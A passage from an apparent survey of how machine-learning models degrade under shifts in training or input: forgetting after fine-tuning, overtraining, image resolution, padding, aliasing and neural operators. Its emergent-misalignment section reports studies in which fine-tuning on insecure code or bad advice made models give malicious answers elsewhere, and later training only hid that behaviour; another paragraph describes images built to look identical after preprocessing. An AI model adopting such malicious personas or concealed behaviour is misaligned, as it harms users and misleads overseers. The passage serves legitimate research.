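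Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, split this increase in loss into two factors, the squared distance moved and the curvature along the direction of movement. An older bound in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the largest eigenvalue of H instead, as if all the movement were in the direction of highest curvature, so it can greatly overestimate the increase. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.0001 in all the others. A step of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the direction of highest curvature but only by about 0.0001 in a random direction.

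*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) notes that the quadratic formula holds only for small moves, because its error grows with the cube of the distance. For larger moves, it can underestimate or overestimate the loss. The earlier network with output w³, a target of 1 and no penalty on the weight has a curvature of 18 at w = 1. For a step of 0.01 from there, the formula is accurate to within a few percent. For a step of 0.5 in either direction, it gives a loss of 2.25, but the true loss is 5.6 at w = 1.5 and 0.77 at w = 0.5.

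In language models, the formula has erred in both directions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, moved the weights of small models along a random direction and along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. On both paths, the formula fitted the loss near the original weights, but farther away the actual loss rose well above the prediction. Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually predicted too much forgetting in models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on computer code. Its overestimates grew with the fine-tuning learning rate and with the amount of text in the original training. The two experiments used different models and data, and neither explains why the results differ. The curvature at the original weights seems to be only a rough guide to how the loss changes over the distances that fine-tuning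 covers.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pre-training, and then fine-tune it. Springer and colleagues found cases in which more pre-training gave a worse starting point for fine-tuning, although it would be expected to give a better one. They named this effect catastrophic overtraining.

Springer and colleagues draw their main evidence from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights and publicly released checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. They took six checkpoints, trained on 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with responses. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction following and averaged the results of three runs.

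Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also did about 2% worse on several benchmarks of reasoning and question answering, which put it level with a model pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on the image tasks kept rising with more pre-training, but the models lost more of their other abilities.

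These drops are small, and they come from a single pre-training run. Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight. The smaller model's drops began at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, it would appear in a model with 7 billion weights at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is not far below 2,500 tokens per weight.

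OLMo-1B's learning rate fell throughout its pre-training, so the later checkpoints had both more training text and a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights at the start of training. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, on general web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training, which the researchers call progressive sensitivity.

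With noise added, perplexity first fell and then rose as pre-training got longer. At first the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but later the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. With more noise, perplexity began to rise after less pre-training.

When the learning rate was fixed, fine-tuning, like noise, harmed models more the longer they had been pre-trained. The distance between the old and new weights depended mostly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pre-training, so the longer-trained models were harmed more by moves of similar length. Even with the best learning rate for each model, longer pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets in the main results, and perplexity on the new task itself for two.

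Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that has d inputs and d outputs. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but if noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs every weight, the feature also adds 2dγ²s to the loss. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this increase is 0.5s. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds back 1, so learning it helps even with the noise. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but adds back 0.15, so learning it makes the noisy network worse. Long pre-training mostly adds weak features like this, which improve the model only when its weights are not disturbed.

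A similar result provably holds for fine-tuning in the same network when the new task is different enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the old weights delays the turning point, but the model then fits the new task less well.

### More text or a lower learning rate?

Other groups have since found the same growth in sensitivity. Watts and colleagues saw it in their own models, which had 20 to 150 million weights and trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Kwok and colleagues repeated their test, which slightly changes a model's weights, while fine-tuning OLMo checkpoints on mathematics problems. They found that longer pre-training could raise the loss barrier between the changed and unchanged runs. This result concerns the stability of fine-tuning rather than forgetting, but it also suggests that longer pre-training makes the starting point more fragile.

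The cause is less settled. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the falling learning rate during pre-training more than the amount of text. The edge-of-stability result says that gradient descent with learning rate α keeps the sharpness near 2/α or below, so lowering α allows sharper weights. Rofin et al. estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. They studied Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and cut it near the end. Sharpness in both models stayed flat, then rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time.

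Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. An experiment by Watts and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They kept pre-training at 192 billion tokens and varied only the length of the final period in which the learning rate falls. A shorter period led to less forgetting for the same performance on new code.

The final learning rate cannot be the only cause, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. Longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so even that experiment does not fully separate the effect of more training from the effect of low rates. A cleaner test would train models on different amounts of text at a constant learning rate, then lower the rate over the same number of steps for each model.

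### How far the weights can move

Chen and colleagues mapped the basins around several language models, the regions within which the weights can move without benchmark scores collapsing. Basin size depended on the ability tested. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, coding failed after smaller weight changes than general knowledge did, so fine-tuning on something else is more likely to damage coding. Larger models had larger basins, while the scores of a Qwen model with half a billion weights declined smoothly, with no clear edge to the basin.

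Moving a model's weights in a fine-tuning direction does an amount of harm between that of a random direction and that of the worst direction. Chen and colleagues drew a line from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to those of an official version fine-tuned on similar data, and scores stayed about as stable along it as in random directions. They drew another line to a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, an instruction dataset that resembles the original data less. The basin was narrower and steeper along this line. They scaled both directions to the same length, so the maps show the harm per unit of distance in each direction, not the total harm from each fine-tuning run.

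They also prove a guarantee for any fine-tuning whatsoever. Suppose a benchmark score between 0 and 1 averages q when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every weight. After fine-tuning has moved the weights by Δ, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one benchmark and Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and q = 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to one half when ‖Δ‖ reaches about 0.0038. But noise of that size on 7 billion weights has a total length of about 250, roughly 65,000 times as far, and the model tolerates it. The guarantee is this weak because it must also cover the worst direction.

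Chen and colleagues report that the basin widens as pre-training continues and suggest that overtraining could protect a model from later damage, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues. The difference may come from what each group measured, because perplexity reflects changes in probability that benchmark scores miss. Longer training could make a model's probabilities more sensitive and also make its correct answers more confident, so that it takes a larger disturbance to change them. Measuring perplexity and benchmark scores on the same checkpoints would test this.

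### Emergent misalignment

A small dataset can also change a model's behaviour on subjects it never mentions. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so the flawed answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself.

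The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group chose after seeing that the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. In mixed datasets of the same size, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

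Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. This lowers the training loss by making the bad advice more probable, but it also makes the characters' other behaviour more probable. A dataset of flawed code contains nothing to counteract changes in the model's answers about politics or relationships. Similarly, retraining the two-weight model on a relabelled point changed its prediction at (1, 0), where there was no training example to prevent the change.

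To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. The web documents they linked most closely to these features included stories about villains and domination. These results are good evidence that such features can control the behaviour, but they do not show that fine-tuning works only through them.

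Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning 12 open models on about 5,400 code examples, once with insecure answers and once with secure ones. They compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both of the random seeds used. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights.

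Factors other than model size also matter. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned their models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, although their test sentences overlap in subject with that training data.

In the code experiments, misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven runs that ended misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment, though a test of 720 answers could miss a small effect. Stopping early never worked this well in the medical-advice experiments. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with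 better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. Their finding is compatible with the code results if the early code checkpoints still had a higher training loss.

More fine-tuning can remove most of the visible damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, already trained on insecure code, on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that the second round of training can hide a behaviour without erasing it. In that study, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples passed the standard test, but still gave misaligned answers to two of its eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

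Small fine-tuning datasets can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Small datasets and unlucky seeds

In the insecure-code experiments, Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned with only one of the two random seeds. Fine-tuning is known to give different results with different seeds, especially on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks. The reported variances correspond to a standard deviation in accuracy of about 4.3 percentage points on RTE and 3.6 on COPA, but only 0.3 on QQP and 0.4 on QNLI. The paper suggests that the stable tasks have larger datasets or are simpler to learn.

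Much of the instability in fine-tuning on small datasets seems to come from training for too few steps, at least for BERT, an early language model. The number of examples may matter less. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, with 25 seeds per task. Many more runs failed than with the full datasets. But the smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, because the number of passes through the data was fixed. Training for as many steps as with the full data brought the variation between runs almost back down to the full-data level.

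This advice conflicts with the advice to stop early, because longer fine-tuning gives the weights more time to move away from the old solution. Which risk matters more depends on whether anyone needs the old abilities.

*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher et al., 2023) lists other explanations. In runs that ended worse than chance, gradients had nearly vanished on their way through the network. With a small dataset, many solutions are also equally good, so the order of examples or the starting values of new weights can decide which one training finds. The size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure it. Du and Nguyen found that measures based on accuracy, predictions and internal activity do not always give consistent results, and differ most for the more stable models (*Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, 2023).

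### Reducing the damage

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to reduce the damage from fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal features had drifted further from the original ones.

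A quadratic loss surface gives one reason why large steps move the weights much further for the same improvement. A gradient step with learning rate α on a slope g with curvature λ moves the weights by αg and lowers the loss by αg²(1 − αλ/2). For a given slope, the distance moved per unit of loss reduction is proportional to 1/(1 − αλ/2), which is 1.1 when αλ is 0.2 and 4 when αλ is 1.5. This factor depends only on the product αλ, so a sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Rofin and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared later, sharper checkpoints with earlier ones.

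When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the resulting misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. In other settings, Springer and colleagues found that small learning rates sometimes preserved a model's old abilities only by preventing it from learning the new task well. Rofin and colleagues did not measure performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so their results do not show how low the rate should go.

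Replay, which mixes some of the old data into fine-tuning, keeps the loss on the old data in the average that training minimises. It can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the best mixture was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data for following instructions and 1.49 times as much for mathematics. For code the figure was only 1.09, possibly because the general text contained almost no code. The researchers shortened the earlier training stage to keep the total number of steps the same. Replay requires the original data or something close to it, which users of other people's models often lack.

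*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests two methods on overtrained models, replay and a gradual shift from the old loss to the new one. Both reduced the harm from long pre-training compared with an abrupt switch, and performance on the new task stayed strong. The damage therefore depends on how training moves from the old dataset to the new one, as well as on the starting model.

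Developers can also start fine-tuning from a flatter point on the loss surface. Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low after small harmful changes. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, its loss on the original kind of text rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model with ordinary pre-training, which is 80% less forgetting. The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was also lower, as the quadratic formula would suggest.

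The gains were smaller in OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues applied the method during another 50 billion tokens of training. Later fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset caused 22 to 35% less forgetting. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement for a fourth dataset, about music. The model's average benchmark score before fine-tuning was also slightly lower, at 42.9 instead of 43.2.

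Sharpness-aware training roughly doubles the computation per step. Using it only for the last 10% of pre-training adds about 10% to the total computation, and in the small models this kept much of the benefit. A higher peak learning rate in pre-training also reduced forgetting without extra computation, but too high a rate made the original model worse. Chen and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to the weights throughout the pre-training of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. The model learned more slowly at first, but when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier performance than models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation or a form of dropout.

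## Experiments that change image size or grid resolution

Unlike fine-tuning, resizing the input changes the loss surface but not the weights. Weights that give a low loss on 224-pixel images can give a high loss on 64-pixel copies of the same photographs.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, made the classic measurements. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier, on ImageNet at several image sizes, then tested the frozen networks at other sizes. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly:

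| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Moderate changes in image size do little harm to a network's performance, but large changes ruin it. Every network performed best on images somewhat larger than those it trained on.

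### Objects at a new scale

A convolutional filter keeps its size in pixels when the image grows, so a dog that spans 100 pixels in one copy of a photograph and 200 in another activates different filters. Convolution has no built-in tolerance for changes in scale, so the network has to learn it from examples at many scales.

Standard training shows objects at many sizes, but on average they appear larger than they do in testing. During training, the software cuts out a random region covering 8 to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels, which magnifies its contents. For testing, it shrinks the whole photograph until the shorter side measures 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. Touvron and colleagues calculated that objects in test images appear at about 0.80 times their training size on average. Making the test images 1.25 times larger, or 280 pixels wide, should cancel this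 difference, and 288 pixels worked best among the sizes they tested.

They checked the explanation by training networks on random crops of a fixed size, which removes the random magnification. Such a network, trained at 224 pixels, gained only 0.6 percentage points from larger test images, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary network. When tested at 384 pixels, it lost 2.9 points, while the ordinary network still gained 0.7.

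### Pooled activations and a cheap repair

ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 feature maps over all the map's cells just before its final layer, so images of any size produce 2,048 numbers. A 224-pixel image gives 7×7 maps, so each number is an average of 49 values. A 64-pixel image gives 2×2 maps, so each number is an average of only four values and varies much more. When the network trained at 224 pixels was given 64-pixel images, the share of these averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer had learned its weights on the narrower distribution produced by 224-pixel images.

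Touvron and colleagues repaired the network by fine-tuning only the final layer and the last batch normalisation at the new size. For 384-pixel images, this raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%, above the 78.2% of a network trained at 384 pixels throughout. The whole procedure took 151.5 hours on one processor instead of 348.5. For 64-pixel images, the repair raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%, still far below the 63.2% of a network trained at that size. Most of that gap probably comes from the earlier layers, which the repair does not change.

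Correcting the statistics without fine-tuning hardly helped. When the researchers adjusted the activations before the last rectified linear unit to match their original distribution, accuracy rose by 0.4 points at 64 pixels and fell by 0.7 at 288. The statistics do change with image size, but fine-tuning evidently does more than restore them. It may also adapt the final layer to what each feature indicates at the new scale.

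### Padding

Most convolutional layers pad their input with zeros so that a 3×3 filter can also be centred on cells at the edge. As an image grows, a smaller share of its cells lie at the edge, because a feature map of m×m cells has 4(m − 1) edge cells. ResNet-50's last feature map has one cell for every 32 pixels of image width, so a 224-pixel image gives a 7×7 map with 24 of its 49 cells (49%) at the edge. A 320-pixel image gives a 10×10 map with 36% of its cells at the edge.

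Zero padding alone can change the pooled features when the image size changes. Suppose a map contains the value 1 everywhere and a 3×3 filter averages the nine values it covers. The output is 1 in the interior, 2/3 along the edges, where three of the nine values are padding, and 4/9 in the corners, where five are. The average over the whole output is 0.82 for a 7×7 map and 0.87 for a 10×10 map, so the pooled feature rises by 6% even though both maps contain only 1s.

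*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) traced a traffic-light detector's missed detections to padding. The detector found a light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. The researchers fed the detector an all-zero image, so any pattern in its feature maps had to come from the network itself. Lines appeared along the borders of the maps and spread inwards from layer to layer. These lines biased the detector towards "background" in a band near the top of the picture, where a clearly visible light scored only 7%. When the researchers padded with mirrored values instead of zeros, the detector could find lights in that band.

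Layers can also use padding unevenly. If a filter of width three moves two places at a time along a row of four values, a b c d, with a zero at each end, it covers (0, a, b) and then (b, c, d), and never reaches the zero on the right. With five values, it covers (0, a, b), (b, c, d) and (d, e, 0), using both zeros. ResNet has five layers that move in steps of two, and all of them use the padding evenly only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225 or 257. At the usual width of 224, all five use it unevenly.

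Alsallakh and colleagues trained five classifiers at 224 pixels and again at 225, adding a constant line of pixels that contained no new information. Accuracy rose by 0.30 to 0.61 points. Each gain is small enough to be partly luck, but all five networks improved, and their average filters became more symmetrical.

These networks were retrained, and frozen ones may react differently. When Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test images one pixel at a time, a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy dropped sharply just after 256 pixels, where the last feature map grows from 8×8 to 9×9 cells. The padding is symmetric at 257 pixels, but the network had learned its filters with asymmetric padding, which could explain part of the drop. Touvron and colleagues attribute it more generally to border effects.

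*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that at least 1.5 to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting the padding at the image border, and that networks use this information to make some classes more or less likely from the start. In a larger image, most objects are more cells away from the border, which changes the information these filters provide.

### Position codes and current image models

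Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and add to each one a position code, a vector that marks where the patch lies. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14×14 = 196 positions and a 384-pixel image has 576. If a network trained on 224-pixel images learned a separate code for each position, it has no codes for the 380 additional positions in a 384-pixel image.

The usual remedy is to stretch the old grid of position codes over the new one and interpolate between neighbours. Halfway between two perpendicular codes of length 1, the interpolated code has a length of only 0.71, and the later layers may not have been trained on codes that short. Neighbouring codes are usually similar, so the distortion is smaller in practice. Computing the codes from coordinates avoids interpolation, but the network still hasn't been trained on coordinates outside the original range. The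 same problem arises with texts longer than those used in training.

Many current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, avoid unfamiliar sizes by resizing each picture to a standard size or cutting it into standard-size tiles. A third approach is to train the model on pictures of many sizes and let the number of patches vary. Resizing loses detail, and tiling cuts through objects. Training on many sizes helps only to the extent that those sizes cover the pictures users supply.

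### Shifts and enlargements of one pixel

Shifting or enlarging an image by one pixel can change a classifier's prediction. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph and shifted the crop's position by one pixel. In two others, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a larger background and moved it by one pixel. In the last, they kept the photograph in place but enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels.

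In these tests, the share of predictions that changed depended strongly on the size of the embedded photograph. It was about 10% when the photograph nearly filled the frame, as in training, and about 30% for the more modern networks when the photograph measured about 100 pixels. These figures include changes that corrected a mistake.

The cause is that many layers keep only every second value. For example, a layer that outputs the larger value in each successive pair turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, with the end value wrapping around, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The layer samples the row too coarsely to represent its detail, and the lost detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing.

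*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applied the standard remedy of blurring a signal before discarding values. In the example, blurring changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. With blurring, ResNet-50 assigned the same class after two different shifts to 91.3% of ImageNet images, up from 89.2%, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%.

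When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small embedded photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions. They attribute the remaining sensitivity to the steps after the blur. In one of their examples, a blurred and subsampled signal is (0, 4, 4, 0) before a shift and (1, 6, 1, 0) after it. Both add up to 8, so an average over the map would not change. But if the next unit passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

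Training on randomly shifted images helps mostly for pictures that resemble the training set. Azulay and Weiss found that shifts changed almost no predictions for typical photographs, such as a close-up of a dog's face, but up to 30% for unusual ones. Removing all the layers that skip values made a small network on CIFAR-10 completely insensitive to shifts and kept its accuracy at about the same level, roughly 80%, but this takes too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves the same invariance with less computation for shifts that wrap around the edges, and *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends it to fractions of a pixel. Real shifts don't wrap around, because new scenery enters at one edge.

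### Neural operators on finer grids

Neural operators are networks that learn to solve physical equations. For example, a neural operator for fluid flow through a porous material takes a map of how easily the fluid passes at each point and outputs a map of the fluid's pressure. Producing training examples on a fine grid takes a lot of computation, so researchers would like to train on coarse grids and use the network on fine ones, which they call zero-shot super-resolution.

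The Fourier neural operator, the best-known design, seems suited to changes in grid resolution. Each layer splits the values on the grid into waves, multiplies each wave by a learned weight, recombines the waves and applies a non-linear function at every point. Because each weight applies to a wave rather than a grid point, the same weights can be used on a grid of any size.

Aliasing can make a neural operator compute something different when the grid resolution changes. A grid with 16 points across can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. At those 16 points, a cosine wave of 10 cycles has the same values as one of 6. If a layer squares a wave of 5 cycles, the result contains a wave of 10. On the 16-point grid, the next layer receives that wave as 6 cycles and applies the weight for 6. On a 32-point grid, it receives 10 cycles and either applies a different weight or discards the wave. *Representation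 Equivalent Neural Operators* (2023) shows that the usual activation functions also create waves too fine for the grid.

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, measured the errors on the porous-flow problem. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained on | Tested on 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
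|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32×32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64×64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128×128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network did best on the grid it trained on and worse on finer or coarser ones. On the finest grid, the network trained on the coarsest grid had more than seven times the error of the one trained at full resolution.

A finer grid usually shows finer detail, so a network may fail on it only because it never saw such detail in training. To test this, Sakarvadia and colleagues filtered all the data to remove waves above 8 cycles, so that finer grids added points but no information. The networks still failed on grids they weren't trained on, and they produced fine waves that were in neither the training nor the test data. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the grid at 128×128 and varied only the amount of fine detail, and errors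 rose again. Activation functions designed to limit aliasing did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that data on a new grid is unlike the training data. This fits the results, but it describes the failure more than it explains it.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no method trained only on coarse-grid data can, in general, predict accurately on a finer grid. Two physical laws can agree at every point of the coarse grid and differ in between, so a method can't distinguish them however much coarse data it has. In their construction, on a grid m times finer, every method has an expected squared error of at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m) for some law, where a is the smallest absolute value an input may take and 1 is the largest. With a = 1, this lower bound is 0.125 on a grid twice as fine.

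Success becomes possible if the solutions are smooth. In one dimension, suppose that neither the true solution nor the prediction has a slope steeper than c, and that the training grid has N evenly spaced points. Then on any finer even grid that contains these points,

error ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c²/N²

For c = 1, the last term is 0.03 with 16 points and 0.0005 with 128. It depends on the training grid and hardly at all on the test grid's resolution. In practice, the assumed value of c is the least reliable part, because a network can produce fine ripples between its training points even when the true solution has none.

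The theory behind the original claim depends on similar conditions. *Neural Operator* (2021) proves that the error from using a grid disappears as the grid gets finer. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) adds that the error on grids finer than the training grid can be made arbitrarily small if the network is flexible enough and trains almost perfectly on a sufficiently fine grid. In the porous-flow experiments, the increase in error at higher resolution does not yet clearly shrink as the training grid gets finer. Testing at twice the training resolution raised the error by 3.2 units for a 16×16 training grid, 0.9 for 32×32 and 3.7 for 64×64, although the last figure varied widely between runs.

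Other recent tests give mixed results. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) reports that for rapidly oscillating inputs, the error stayed nearly constant across several coarse grids and fell only once the grid was fine enough to represent the oscillations. *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) reports that success on finer grids depended heavily on the problem, and that supplying proportionally more measurements did not fix the failure in either of the two-dimensional cases.

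The most favourable result comes from *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (2025), which describes a neural operator trained to reconstruct 256×256 scans. At 512×512, its images were 3 decibels better than a convolutional network's, or about half the squared error. The convolutional network's filters covered only half as much of the enlarged scan, while the neural operator's filters grew in proportion to the scan. But the 512×512 reference images had been enlarged from smaller ones, so the test did not require any new fine detail.

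Training on several grids is the most reliable remedy so far. Sakarvadia and colleagues kept errors low on all four porous-flow grids by training on a mixture with 70% of the examples on the coarsest grid and 10% on each of the others. Training on only two grids helped mainly on those two. Converting every input to one grid used in training avoids aliasing, but the network then cannot predict detail finer than that grid can represent.

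### Resizing software

A network's input can also change unintentionally. Most image models receive photographs that software has already decoded and resized, and two programs can produce different pixels from the same file with nominally the same method. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which two common libraries shrank the same synthetic 6×6 image to solid black (Pillow) and solid white (OpenCV). Both used the "nearest neighbour" method, which copies single pixels, but they copied different pixels because they rounded positions differently.

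Programs also differ in how much they blur before shrinking. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow averages over a wider area as the reduction grows, while OpenCV's bicubic method always uses the same area. That area is four pixels wide, so when OpenCV shrinks an image eightfold in each direction, only about a quarter of the original pixels affect the result. Fine patterns can then turn into false coarse ones before the network receives the image.

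These differences can change a model's predictions. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) shows an image for which Inception-v3, an older classifier, gave a different list of the five most likely classes when only the resizing method changed. It also notes that developers often do not report which method they used. *SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy dropped when the images were decoded with a different program from the one used in training.

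Resizing can hide part of a picture from a model. If a program halves an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, raising one pixel by 20 and lowering the next by 20 leaves the result unchanged. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) used this to construct pairs of visibly different pictures that become identical in the preprocessing of current vision-language models. With changes of 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the method worked for 48 of 200 test images, but only eight pairs remained under a stricter rule that the added marks stay legible. The images first had to be resized so that the program would halve them exactly, and pairs made for simple averaging no longer matched under a smoother method such as Lanczos.

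It is less clear how much ordinary differences between resizing programs matter. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* found that a classifier's response depended on the program used, but its tests do not establish that classifiers are more fragile to such changes than to others of the same size.

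## Experiments that change sequence length

A longer text poses the same problem for a language model as a larger picture does for an image classifier, because the loss changes even though the weights stay the same. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and apply the same weights to any number of them.

Attention makes this possible. From each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁ to s_N of the N tokens into attention weights that add up to 1:

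attention weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)]

The token then receives the average of all the values, weighted in this way.

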